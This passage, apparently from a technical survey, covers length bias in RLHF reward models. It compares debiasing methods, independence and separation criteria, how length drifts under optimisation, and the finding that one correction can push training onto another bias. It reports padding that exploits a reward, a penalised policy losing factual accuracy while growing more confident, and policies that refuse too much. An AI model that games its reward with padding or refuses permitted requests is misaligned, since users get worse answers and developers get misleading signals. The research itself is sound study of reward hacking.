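Outside mathematics, Fein and colleagues don't hold quality fixed. For general instructions, they build the probe from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, without checking which are better. The probe therefore includes whatever makes long answers more useful, and removing it comes closer to enforcing independence within each prompt. Even on mathematics problems, they judge success partly by how close the correlation within prompts gets to zero, although that isn't their stated target. Its average size there fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy is a more relevant measure, and the solution that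 the reward models scored highest out of 64 was correct in 62.8% of cases after the correction, compared with 62.1% before it and 61.2% after calibration by the method of Huang and colleagues.

### Correctness step by step

In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply a similar definition to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. They define length bias as the unwanted change in a step's score when its length changes but its meaning and correctness stay the same. To test for it, they duplicated steps or had a language model rewrite them at greater length. The longer versions consistently got higher scores.

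CoLD adds a second network, the bias estimator $b$, which sees a noisy version of the step so that it picks up surface features more than meaning. The corrected score of a step is

$$r^* = r\,\sigma(b) - c\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell$$

where $r$ is the original score, $\ell$ is the step's length, and $c$ and $\alpha$ set the strength of the corrections. Training fits the product $r\,\sigma(b)$ to labels of correctness. It also penalises the squared correlation between $r$ and length, and rewards a high squared correlation between $b$ and length.

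The training objective does not match the definition, because it penalises the correlation between score and length over all steps, correct and incorrect together, and so targets the weaker form of independence. Zheng and colleagues note that extremely short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so length is partly informative here too. The final $-\alpha\ell$ term lowers the score of every long step, whether or not it is correct. If training had already removed the direct length effect, this term would make that effect negative.

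The method nonetheless gives good results in the domain it was designed for. When the reward model picked the best of 16 Llama-3-70B solutions to each competition problem in MATH500, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2% and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313. When two weaker models wrote the solutions, accuracy rose by 0.2 and 1.0 points. A length penalty alone shortened the chosen Llama-3-70B solutions but did not improve accuracy on MATH500.

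Selecting among complete solutions may hide some over-correction, because preferring the shorter of two correct solutions does not lower the score when only the final answer is measured. The same preference could make a legal memo worse, since a shorter answer may leave out an exception that the reader needs.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also has a training objective that differs from its test. Its method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal state into a "causal" part, $z^c$, and a "non-causal" part, $z^{nc}$. The reward depends only on $z^c$. A second output layer is trained to predict the preference label from $z^{nc}$, while the split is trained to make that prediction fail. Another term in the objective requires the two parts together to preserve the information in the original state.

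The paper states that the reward should be independent of the non-causal features, but its length test uses only chosen answers. The test therefore holds the label fixed, as separation requires. The average reward varied across length groups with a standard deviation of 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for MMD. These averages compare solutions to different problems, and hard problems tend to need longer solutions, so some of the variation could come from difficulty.

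It is not obvious why CausalRM should remove length. Training removes from $z^{nc}$ anything that predicts the preference label, so if length predicts the label, training pushes it towards $z^c$, where the reward can use it. Only the limit on how much information $z^c' may carry counteracts this, and such a limit discards the least predictive information first. The low figure is encouraging, but it comes from one kind of data, and the training objective does not guarantee that it will recur where length strongly predicts preference.

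A reward model that gave every answer the same score would also pass a length test, so the paper includes a second check. The researchers changed only the final answer of a mathematical solution, which changes its correctness but barely changes its length. Replacing a correct answer with a wrong one lowered CausalRM's reward in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for an ordinary reward model. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raised the reward in 86.6% and 63.7% of cases, respectively. Developers who claim that a reward model ignores length could run both checks.

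### Pairs with the same content

Where nobody can verify an answer, a developer can rewrite it at another length and assume that its quality has not changed. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, build training data this way. They start from a pair in which a reward model prefers the longer answer $A$ to the shorter answer $B$:

1. Have a language model rewrite $A$ to about the length of $B$, keeping its meaning, which gives $A'$. Also rewrite $B$ to about the length of $A$. Make several versions of each.
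2. Score each rewritten answer against the original it now matches in length. If the preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, classify the pair as length-biased.
3. For a length-biased pair, add the reversed comparisons to the training data, with labels such as "$B$ is better than $A'$".
4. Also add comparisons of equal length in which a rewrite has removed or falsified some of the content, labelled so that the original wins.

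Of 49,861 pairs, 47.4% met the test for length bias, but that figure probably includes pairs in which the longer answer was better. Kim and colleagues allow large differences in length, and shortening a detailed answer to match a brief one may remove a caveat or an example. A change in the reward model's preference would then be justified. An automatic check for preserved meaning rejected fewer than 1% of these rewrites, so either the rewriting was very good or the check was too loose.

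The method also takes its new labels from the biased reward model, and no person checks whether $B$ is better than $A'$. This assumes that the model ranks responses correctly once their lengths match, which holds only if length is its only serious bias.

Comparing answers of equal length has the same limitation as the method of Cai and colleagues. A general preference for length nearly cancels in every new comparison, so the data don't directly train the model to drop it. To do that, a developer would need to add pairs with the same content but different lengths, labelled as ties or, if the extra words only waste the reader's time, as wins for the shorter answer.

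Kim and colleagues tested the reward models on pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original model agreed with people in 24.9% of these pairs, and the same model agreed in 49.3% after full fine-tuning on the new data. On the first version of RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%, the original model averaged 48.6% and the fine-tuned model 50.6%. These figures could describe a model that has stopped preferring long answers but has little other basis for choosing between answers.

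The policies' win rates suggest that some signal remained in the corrected reward. Against a fixed opponent, the policy trained with the corrected reward won 32.6% of comparisons, compared with 28.5% for the policy trained with the original reward, although its answers were little more than half as long. After adjustment for length, the win rates were 37.2% and 19.0%.

Rewriting also holds content fixed rather than helpfulness, so a reward model that scores a padded answer and its concise original equally still rewards length slightly. This under-correction is minor for most purposes, but it would matter if a policy could add padding without limit.

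### What a poor stand-in does to the reward

The Gaussian pool of the worked example, in which helpfulness $Q$ and length $L$ have a correlation of $\rho = 0.4$, shows how much the quality of the stand-in matters. Suppose the reward model knows $Q$ exactly, and the developer adjusts the reward

$$r = Q + bL$$

until it satisfies separation with respect to a rating $Y = Q + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error unrelated to length. The reliability $\kappa$ is the share of the variance of the ratings that comes from helpfulness, so the variance of $Y$ is $1/\kappa$.

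Separation requires that reward and length have no covariance left once the rating is fixed:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,L) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,Y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,L)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} = 0$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(r,L)=\rho+b$, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,Y)=1+b\rho$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,L)=\rho$. Putting these in gives

$$\rho + b = \kappa\rho\,(1+b\rho), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = -\frac{\rho\,(1-\kappa)}{1-\rho^2\kappa}$$

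With a perfect rating, $\kappa=1$ and the direct length effect $b$ is 0. With $\kappa=0.5$, $b=-0.22$. As $\kappa$ falls to zero, $b$ approaches $-\rho$, the penalty that independence imposes. Noise has this effect because, among answers with the same noisy rating, the longer ones still tend to be more helpful. The developer mistakes this remaining difference for bias and removes it.

The same formula applies to binary labels if $\kappa$ is the squared correlation between label and helpfulness. The table uses the same pool.

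| What stands for quality | Reliability $\kappa$ | Direct length effect $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness itself | 1 | 0 |
| A correct mark for the better half of the answers | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| A correct record of which of two random answers is better | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| The same record, wrong in a quarter of pairs | 0.16 | −0.35 |
| Nothing (independence) | 0 | −0.40 |

A preference label is therefore a poor stand-in for quality even when the annotator never makes a mistake, because it records only that an answer beat its rival, and a mediocre answer can beat a bad one. For a reward like this, a conditional penalty applied separately to chosen and rejected answers does about 70% as much damage as enforcing marginal independence, and nearly 90% as much with realistic annotators. Conditioning on the label helps, but less than the names "marginal" and "conditional" suggest.

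Now suppose that the raters also like length for its own sake, so that $Y = Q + dL + \varepsilon$ with $d$ above zero. If the random error has variance $s^2$, the same calculation gives

$$b = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,d \;-\; s^2\rho}{(1-\rho^2) + s^2}$$

Here $b$ is a weighted average of $d$, the raters' bias, and $-\rho$, the penalty under independence. If there is no random error, $b$ equals $d$ and the whole bias passes into the reward, but as the error grows, $b$ approaches $-\rho$ regardless of the bias.

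The two errors work in opposite directions and can hide each other. Let $d = 0.2$ and $s^2 = 1$, which gives a reliability of 0.5 before the bias is added. Then $b$ is −0.13 and the reward over-corrects. If the developer averages the ratings of four people with the same taste, $s^2$ falls to 0.25 and $b$ rises to +0.06, so padding now raises the reward. Adding annotators reduces the noise but not a bias they share. A developer who collects more ratings should therefore also test the reward model on padded answers.

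In the fairness literature, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove a more hopeful result about biased labels in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They show that when the labelling process treats one group unfairly, for instance by marking some of its good cases as bad, a learner can under certain conditions recover the best possible classifier by minimising error subject to equal opportunity. Equal opportunity, which is half of separation, requires the classifier to accept cases labelled good at the same rate in each group.

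Separation can be required among answers marked good or among answers marked bad, and the choice matters if annotators mark some good short answers as bad at random. The short answers still marked good are a fair sample of the good short answers, so comparing them with good long answers is sound. But the short answers marked bad now include some good ones. An unbiased reward scores those highly, which would violate full separation.

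When an annotator labelling a preference pair picks the longer answer although it is worse, a weak long answer joins the chosen group and a better short answer joins the rejected group. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs, and annotators wrongly pick it in a quarter of the rest. An unbiased reward model that is right 80% of the time will match 80% of the labels that favour the shorter answer, but only 71% of those that favour the longer one. Equalising the two rates would push the model towards longer answers.

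Blum and Stangl's theorem also assumes that good cases are equally common in both groups, which cannot hold when length is partly informative. Their result still suggests looking for a set of judgements in which the bias can run in only one direction. One such set is the pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer despite a general preference for longer ones. A developer can use these pairs to check whether a reward model unfairly penalizes short answers, but needs other evidence, such as verified answers, to check whether it treats long ones fairly.

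## What happens when a policy is optimised against the debiased reward

Independence, separation and sufficiency all describe a reward on a fixed set of answers. Training a policy against that reward changes the set, because answers with high rewards become more common. The developer then cares about the length and helpfulness of the new answers, which a covariance measured before training can partly predict.

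### How fast average length moves

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi_\eta(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z_\eta(x)}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Here $Z_\eta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\eta$ measures how hard the developer optimises. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof. For any policy $\mu$, the training objective can be rewritten as

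$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z_\eta - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\eta)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second subtracts a distance that is zero only when $\mu$ equals $\pi_\eta$, so every other policy scores lower.

Now let $\eta$ grow and follow the average length of the answers to one prompt, which is $\sum_y \ell(y)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r}/Z_\eta$. Differentiating the exponential brings down a factor $r$, and differentiating $Z_\eta$ subtracts the average reward:

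$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[\ell\mid x] = \mathbb{E}_\eta[\ell r\mid x] - \mathbb{E}_\eta[\ell\mid x]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r\mid x] = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta(r,\ell\mid x)$$

The rate at which average length changes therefore equals the covariance of reward and length under the current policy. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states this identity for any score and any measurable property of an answer, so it also applies to helpfulness, confidence or the number of bullet points.

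The covariance is taken within each prompt, so a correlation pooled over many prompts does not reliably predict what training will do. If the covariance is zero only on average over prompts, answers can get longer on some prompts and shorter on others while the average length stays the same.

The covariance also changes as the policy changes. A developer who measures it on the reference policy learns only the initial rate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives the total change:

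$$\mathbb{E}_\eta[\ell\mid x] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[\ell\mid x] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(\ell,\,e^{\eta r}\mid x\big)}{Z_\eta(x)}$$

If reward and length are fully independent among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, length is also independent of $e^{\eta r}$. The right-hand side is then zero for every $\eta$, so optimisation doesn't change the average length. If reward and length are only uncorrelated, the average length's rate of change is guaranteed to be zero only at $\eta = 0$.

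Two earlier examples show how the length distribution can move later. In the five-length example, a straight-line correction left zero correlation but a peak in the average reward at 100 tokens. If every answer gets the average reward for its length, optimising with $\eta = 5$ cuts the average length from 150 tokens to 108, because the policy concentrates on that peak. In the other example, calibration gave long and short answers the same average reward, but left long answers with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. If half of the reference policy's answers are long, optimising with $\eta = 1$ raises that share to 82%.

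### What each criterion does to length and helpfulness

Suppose the reference policy's answers to one prompt are the pool from the worked example, where helpfulness and length have a correlation of 0.4 and length has a standard deviation of 100 words. The reward model receives the same noisy signal about each answer as before, and the developer scales every reward to a standard deviation of 1. For jointly normal variables, optimisation shifts each variable's average by $\eta$ times its covariance with the reward and leaves the covariances unchanged. The KL divergence grows at a rate of $\eta$ times the variance of the reward, so all three policies are equally far from the reference at $\eta = 1$.

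| Criterion | Gain in helpfulness, in standard deviations | Change in average length | Change beyond what the gain in helpfulness explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.57 | 0 words | −23 words |
| Separation | 0.66 | +26 words | 0 words |
| Sufficiency | 0.70 | +57 words | +29 words |

The last column is based on answers in this pool being, on average, 40 words longer for each standard deviation of added helpfulness. Under separation, answers grow by exactly as much as their added helpfulness would predict. Under independence, they stay the same length, so they are shorter than usual for their quality. Under sufficiency, about half of the added length is padding.

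Independence suits a developer who wants answer length to stay the same, for instance because every token costs money, and who will give up some helpfulness for that. Separation suits a developer who wants better answers and doesn't mind longer ones, as long as length alone earns no reward. With separation, the developer can expect answers to get longer after training, and this growth doesn't prove that a bias remains.

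Sufficiency gives the highest helpfulness here, but the calculation assumes that length keeps the same relation to helpfulness however far the policy moves. That assumption is reasonable for a small amount of optimisation, or for choosing among a few answers that a model has already written. In those cases length is still evidence of helpfulness, and ignoring it wastes information.

Stronger optimisation makes the assumption much less safe. Suppose some answers contain 200 words of filler that don't change their helpfulness. Under sufficiency, the filler adds 0.69 to the reward, as much as an improvement of 1.2 standard deviations in helpfulness. At $\eta = 1$, this doubles the odds of the padded answer against the plain one. At $\beta = 0.05$, or $\eta = 20$, it multiplies them by about a million. A padded answer can therefore be too rare under the reference policy to visibly affect any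 test of sufficiency, yet still become the optimised policy's usual answer.

If length has no direct effect on the reward, the filler does not change these odds at any value of $\eta$. Requiring the reward to be independent of length penalises padding, but it also discourages useful additions.

### Six ways a correction can turn out

The drift identity applies to every property of an answer, so a correction for length also changes how fast other properties move. If a developer subtracts $g\ell$ from the reward, the initial rate for a feature $\phi$ changes by

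$$-\,g\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(\phi,\ell\mid x)$$

If short answers tend to be more confident, for example because hedging takes words, a length penalty also makes the policy more confident, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, where correcting one bias pushes the optimisation towards another.

The comparison is between the policy trained on the corrected reward and the policy trained on the original one. A feature is "spurious" if average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed features are fixed.

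| True reward | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

These labels describe the results of training, not the sign of the direct length effect. A reward that penalises length at equal helpfulness would still count as successful if the original reward was worse and nothing else changed.

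Lamparth and colleagues add that the outcome can depend on which answers the developer used to estimate the correction. In a simulated example, the reward is a curved function of the targeted feature. The slope estimated on answers with low values of that feature was negative, so the correction added a bonus for the feature and produced a contaminated success. The slope estimated on answers with typical values was positive, and subtracting it produced a harmful substitution. The reward model and the reference policy were the same in both cases.

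### Why a fixed test set cannot tell them apart

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers, called an audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score computed on such a set can distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds for accuracy, win rates, correlations and any combination of them, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set.

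The proof constructs a case in which the audit results are identical but the outcomes differ. Each answer has three features, called length, confidence and substance. The true reward is substance alone. The reward model adds up all three, and the correction subtracts length. In the audit set, the features are independent and normally distributed.

The developer then trains from one of four reference policies, which differ only in how length correlates with the other two features among their answers. The audit set contains none of these answers, so every audit score is the same for all four policies. By the rule for $\phi$ above, with $g = 1$, removing length shifts the average of each other feature by $-1/\beta$ times its correlation with length.

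| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with substance | Shift in confidence, times $\beta$ | Shift in true reward, times $\beta$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | −0.5 | slightly below 0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

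In the third row, confidence goes down, so the policy exploits the second bias less than before. The definition counts a shift in either direction as substitution, which is odd because the term suggests pressure moving onto another feature. The theorem doesn't depend on this, since with a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, the audit results are still the same and confidence goes up.

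The linear rewards and normal distributions serve only to simplify the algebra. The formal proof truncates the distributions at a large value to keep rewards bounded. The result does depend on the audit set differing from the reference policy's answers, which is true of the standard reward model benchmarks because they contain answers from many models. The result shows that four such reference policies exist, but not how often real ones differ this much.

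The theorem does not apply if a developer audits the reference policy's own answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ then gives an estimate of what the optimised policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy often produces answers that the reference policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them. This would happen with the kind of padding described above.

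Their second theorem shows that measuring true reward and all the spurious features on the answers of both trained policies is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from the definitions. The developer still has to measure true reward and list the features that matter, and a correction that passes this check may have shifted a feature nobody listed.

Rankings also don't reflect changes of scale. Halving every reward leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling $\beta$. Subtracting a length term usually changes the spread of the rewards, so a corrected reward can produce a different policy partly because it changes how strongly the policy is optimised. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the standard deviation of the rewards before and after a correction.

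Audit scores still partly predict how well an optimised policy will perform. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation with the quality of the result of 0.75 when optimisation meant picking the best of several answers, and 0.61 when it meant reinforcement learning. A developer can use such scores to discard bad reward models, but not to tell whether a particular correction helped.

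### A length penalty in training

To see substitution in a language model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting four times for 600 steps. They tested the policies on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and on factual questions from TriviaQA, for which the model gave free-form answers and stated its confidence.

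| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

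The larger penalty shortened answers and left MMLU unchanged, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by 4. Training without a penalty changed neither TriviaQA accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty must be responsible. Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution. They point to evidence that reward models score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and dropping hedges also reduces the length penalty.

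The evidence that the policy got worse is clearer than the evidence that optimisation pressure shifted to confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, mostly because accuracy fell, and a small rise in confidence doesn't explain why the policy got more answers wrong. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence became stronger on the new answers, which would be more direct evidence of that shift. They also didn't measure whether the policy declined to answer more often.

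Within-prompt independence on the reference policy would have kept the average answer near 192 tokens. The penalty of 4 kept it about there, which suggests that it came close to independence, and its effect on TriviaQA was within the margin of error. The penalty of 8 pushed answers well below their original length, so it probably went beyond independence and made reward and length negatively correlated. The large loss of accuracy is therefore stronger evidence against an excessive penalty than against zero correlation as a target.

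Sycophancy showed no clear trend as the length penalty increased, although the penalty might have encouraged it because answers that side with the user tend to be shorter. When a user pushed back, the policy abandoned a 0.58 share of its correct answers without a penalty, 0.65 with the smaller penalty and 0.60 with the larger one. The rate was already 0.65 before training, so there may have been little room for an increase.

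The experiment covers a small policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and one form of penalty, a fixed amount per token. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, so the four runs differed a good deal. The penalty is meant to prevent padding, but the experiment can't show how much it would have prevented in a longer run, because training capped answers at 256 tokens and the unpenalised policy already averaged 204.

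Results from other models provide some support. Miao and colleagues, whose results Lamparth and colleagues discuss, applied the same form of penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The win rate still declined late in training, and the policies had become over-cautious, refusing too much. Miao and colleagues showed the over-caution with examples and did not compare refusal rates with an unpenalised policy's.

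### Calibration when a policy picks the best answer

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections, Huang and colleagues' calibration and Fein and colleagues' probe. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and, for each of five reward models, selected the answer with the highest score. This selection is a crude form of optimisation, but like training, it compares answers only with others to the same prompt.

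On AlpacaEval's general instructions, calibration nearly removed the pooled correlation between reward and length but left a negative correlation within prompts for the four newer models. The table gives each model's within-prompt correlation and how often the answer picked by the corrected reward beat the one picked by the original reward, after adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After the probe | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe |
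|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration reversed the sign of the correlation for the three Skywork models and made AllenAI's negative correlation more negative. For three of these four models, the correlation within prompts is stronger than before.

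The win rates don't follow these correlations closely. Skywork Qwen 0.6B ends with the most negative correlation in the table, yet its choices improved slightly. The probe brought AllenAI's correlation almost to zero and produced the worst win rate. If zero correlation within prompts were the right target, we would expect the reverse. This evidence is weak because most of the differences are small and the adjustment for length is imperfect, but it doesn't support judging a correction by how close it brings the correlation to zero.

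On school mathematics problems, calibration left positive correlations between reward and length within prompts. The correlation for AllenAI's model rose from 0.030 to 0.146, and the share of its chosen solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Relative to zero correlation, the same method therefore over-penalised length on one kind of prompt and increased the reward for it on another.

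### What 30 published methods measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting preference-based training, including most of the length methods described above. They checked whether each work had measured both true reward and shifts in other features, either in trained policies or at least in answers selected by the reward.

- **Five showed a fall in true reward in some setting.** For two of these, the methods of Huang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues, the evidence is the re-test just described.
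- **Twelve reported better answers but did not track enough other features.** ODIN, RRM, FiMi-RM and the methods of Wang, Cai and Kim and their colleagues are in this group.
- **Thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on true reward.** DIR and the method of Ng and colleagues are among them.

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the lengths in their training data. On web questions, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On a second data set, a policy trained on the balanced data won only 44% of comparisons with one trained on the original data. On a third, the policy trained on balanced data won 57%.

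Park and colleagues added a length penalty directly to DPO, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one summarisation setting, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to about 45%. They described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is.

No work in the survey demonstrated a fully successful correction, which must leave every other spurious feature unchanged, though some may have succeeded. Several methods produced better answers in every reported test, and a developer may reasonably accept a small shift in tone in exchange. The more useful finding is that no work measured how much confidence the trained policies expressed, even though hedging adds words and is an obvious candidate for a length penalty to remove.

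The standard can also be too lenient. Lamparth and colleagues count a shift only if it exceeds the margin of error, so a small study with wide margins may report no shift where a large one would detect it. They suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and training from at least two reference policies.

### Removing the length term by degrees

When a correction lowers true reward without shifting other features, there are two possible explanations. It may have been too large, or length may have carried information that the policy needed. Lamparth and colleagues propose a test that removes only part of the length term:

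$$r_c = r - c\,g\,\ell, \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

Here $g$ is the slope that the full correction removes. The developer trains a policy for each of several values of $c$, with the same $\beta$, and measures each policy's true reward. If some partial correction does better than no correction, the full correction was too large and can be scaled back. If none does, the correction removed something useful, and scaling the correction back won't recover it.

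In the worked example's pool, this test can give the wrong answer. Let the reward be $Q + 0.5L$, which is helpfulness plus a bonus for length. The slope of this reward on length is 0.9, so removing the whole slope leaves $Q - 0.4L$, while removing 56% of it leaves $Q$.

| Share of the length term removed | Direct length effect | Gain in helpfulness, same $\beta$ | Gain in helpfulness, same $\beta$ and rewards rescaled to equal spread |
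|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
| 56% | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All | −0.4 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The developer should rescale the rewards to have equal spread before running the test, as Lamparth and colleagues advise for corrections in general. Each policy then moves equally far from the reference, and the partial correction, the one that satisfies separation, performs best. Without rescaling, the uncorrected rewards are more spread out, so with the same $\beta$ the policy trained on them moves further from the reference. That alone makes any correction seem harmful and the length bonus seem like useful information.

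The rescaled figures also show that both explanations can be true. The full correction is too large because length carries information about helpfulness. When length is partly informative, the test is more useful for finding how much of the length term to remove than for choosing between the explanations.

Lamparth and colleagues did not run the test on the two corrections they re-examined. Their training runs with penalties of 0, 4 and 8 roughly approximate it, and TriviaQA accuracy never rose above its level with no penalty. Three settings are too few to rule out a gain from a smaller penalty, and factual accuracy is only one part of helpfulness.

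The test requires training a policy for each value of $c$, so a developer may want to choose $c$ on a fixed benchmark instead. Huang and colleagues found that the constant with the same role in their calibration gave the best accuracy on RewardBench near 1.4, which removes more than the whole estimated length effect. A policy trained with that value could still lose useful length.
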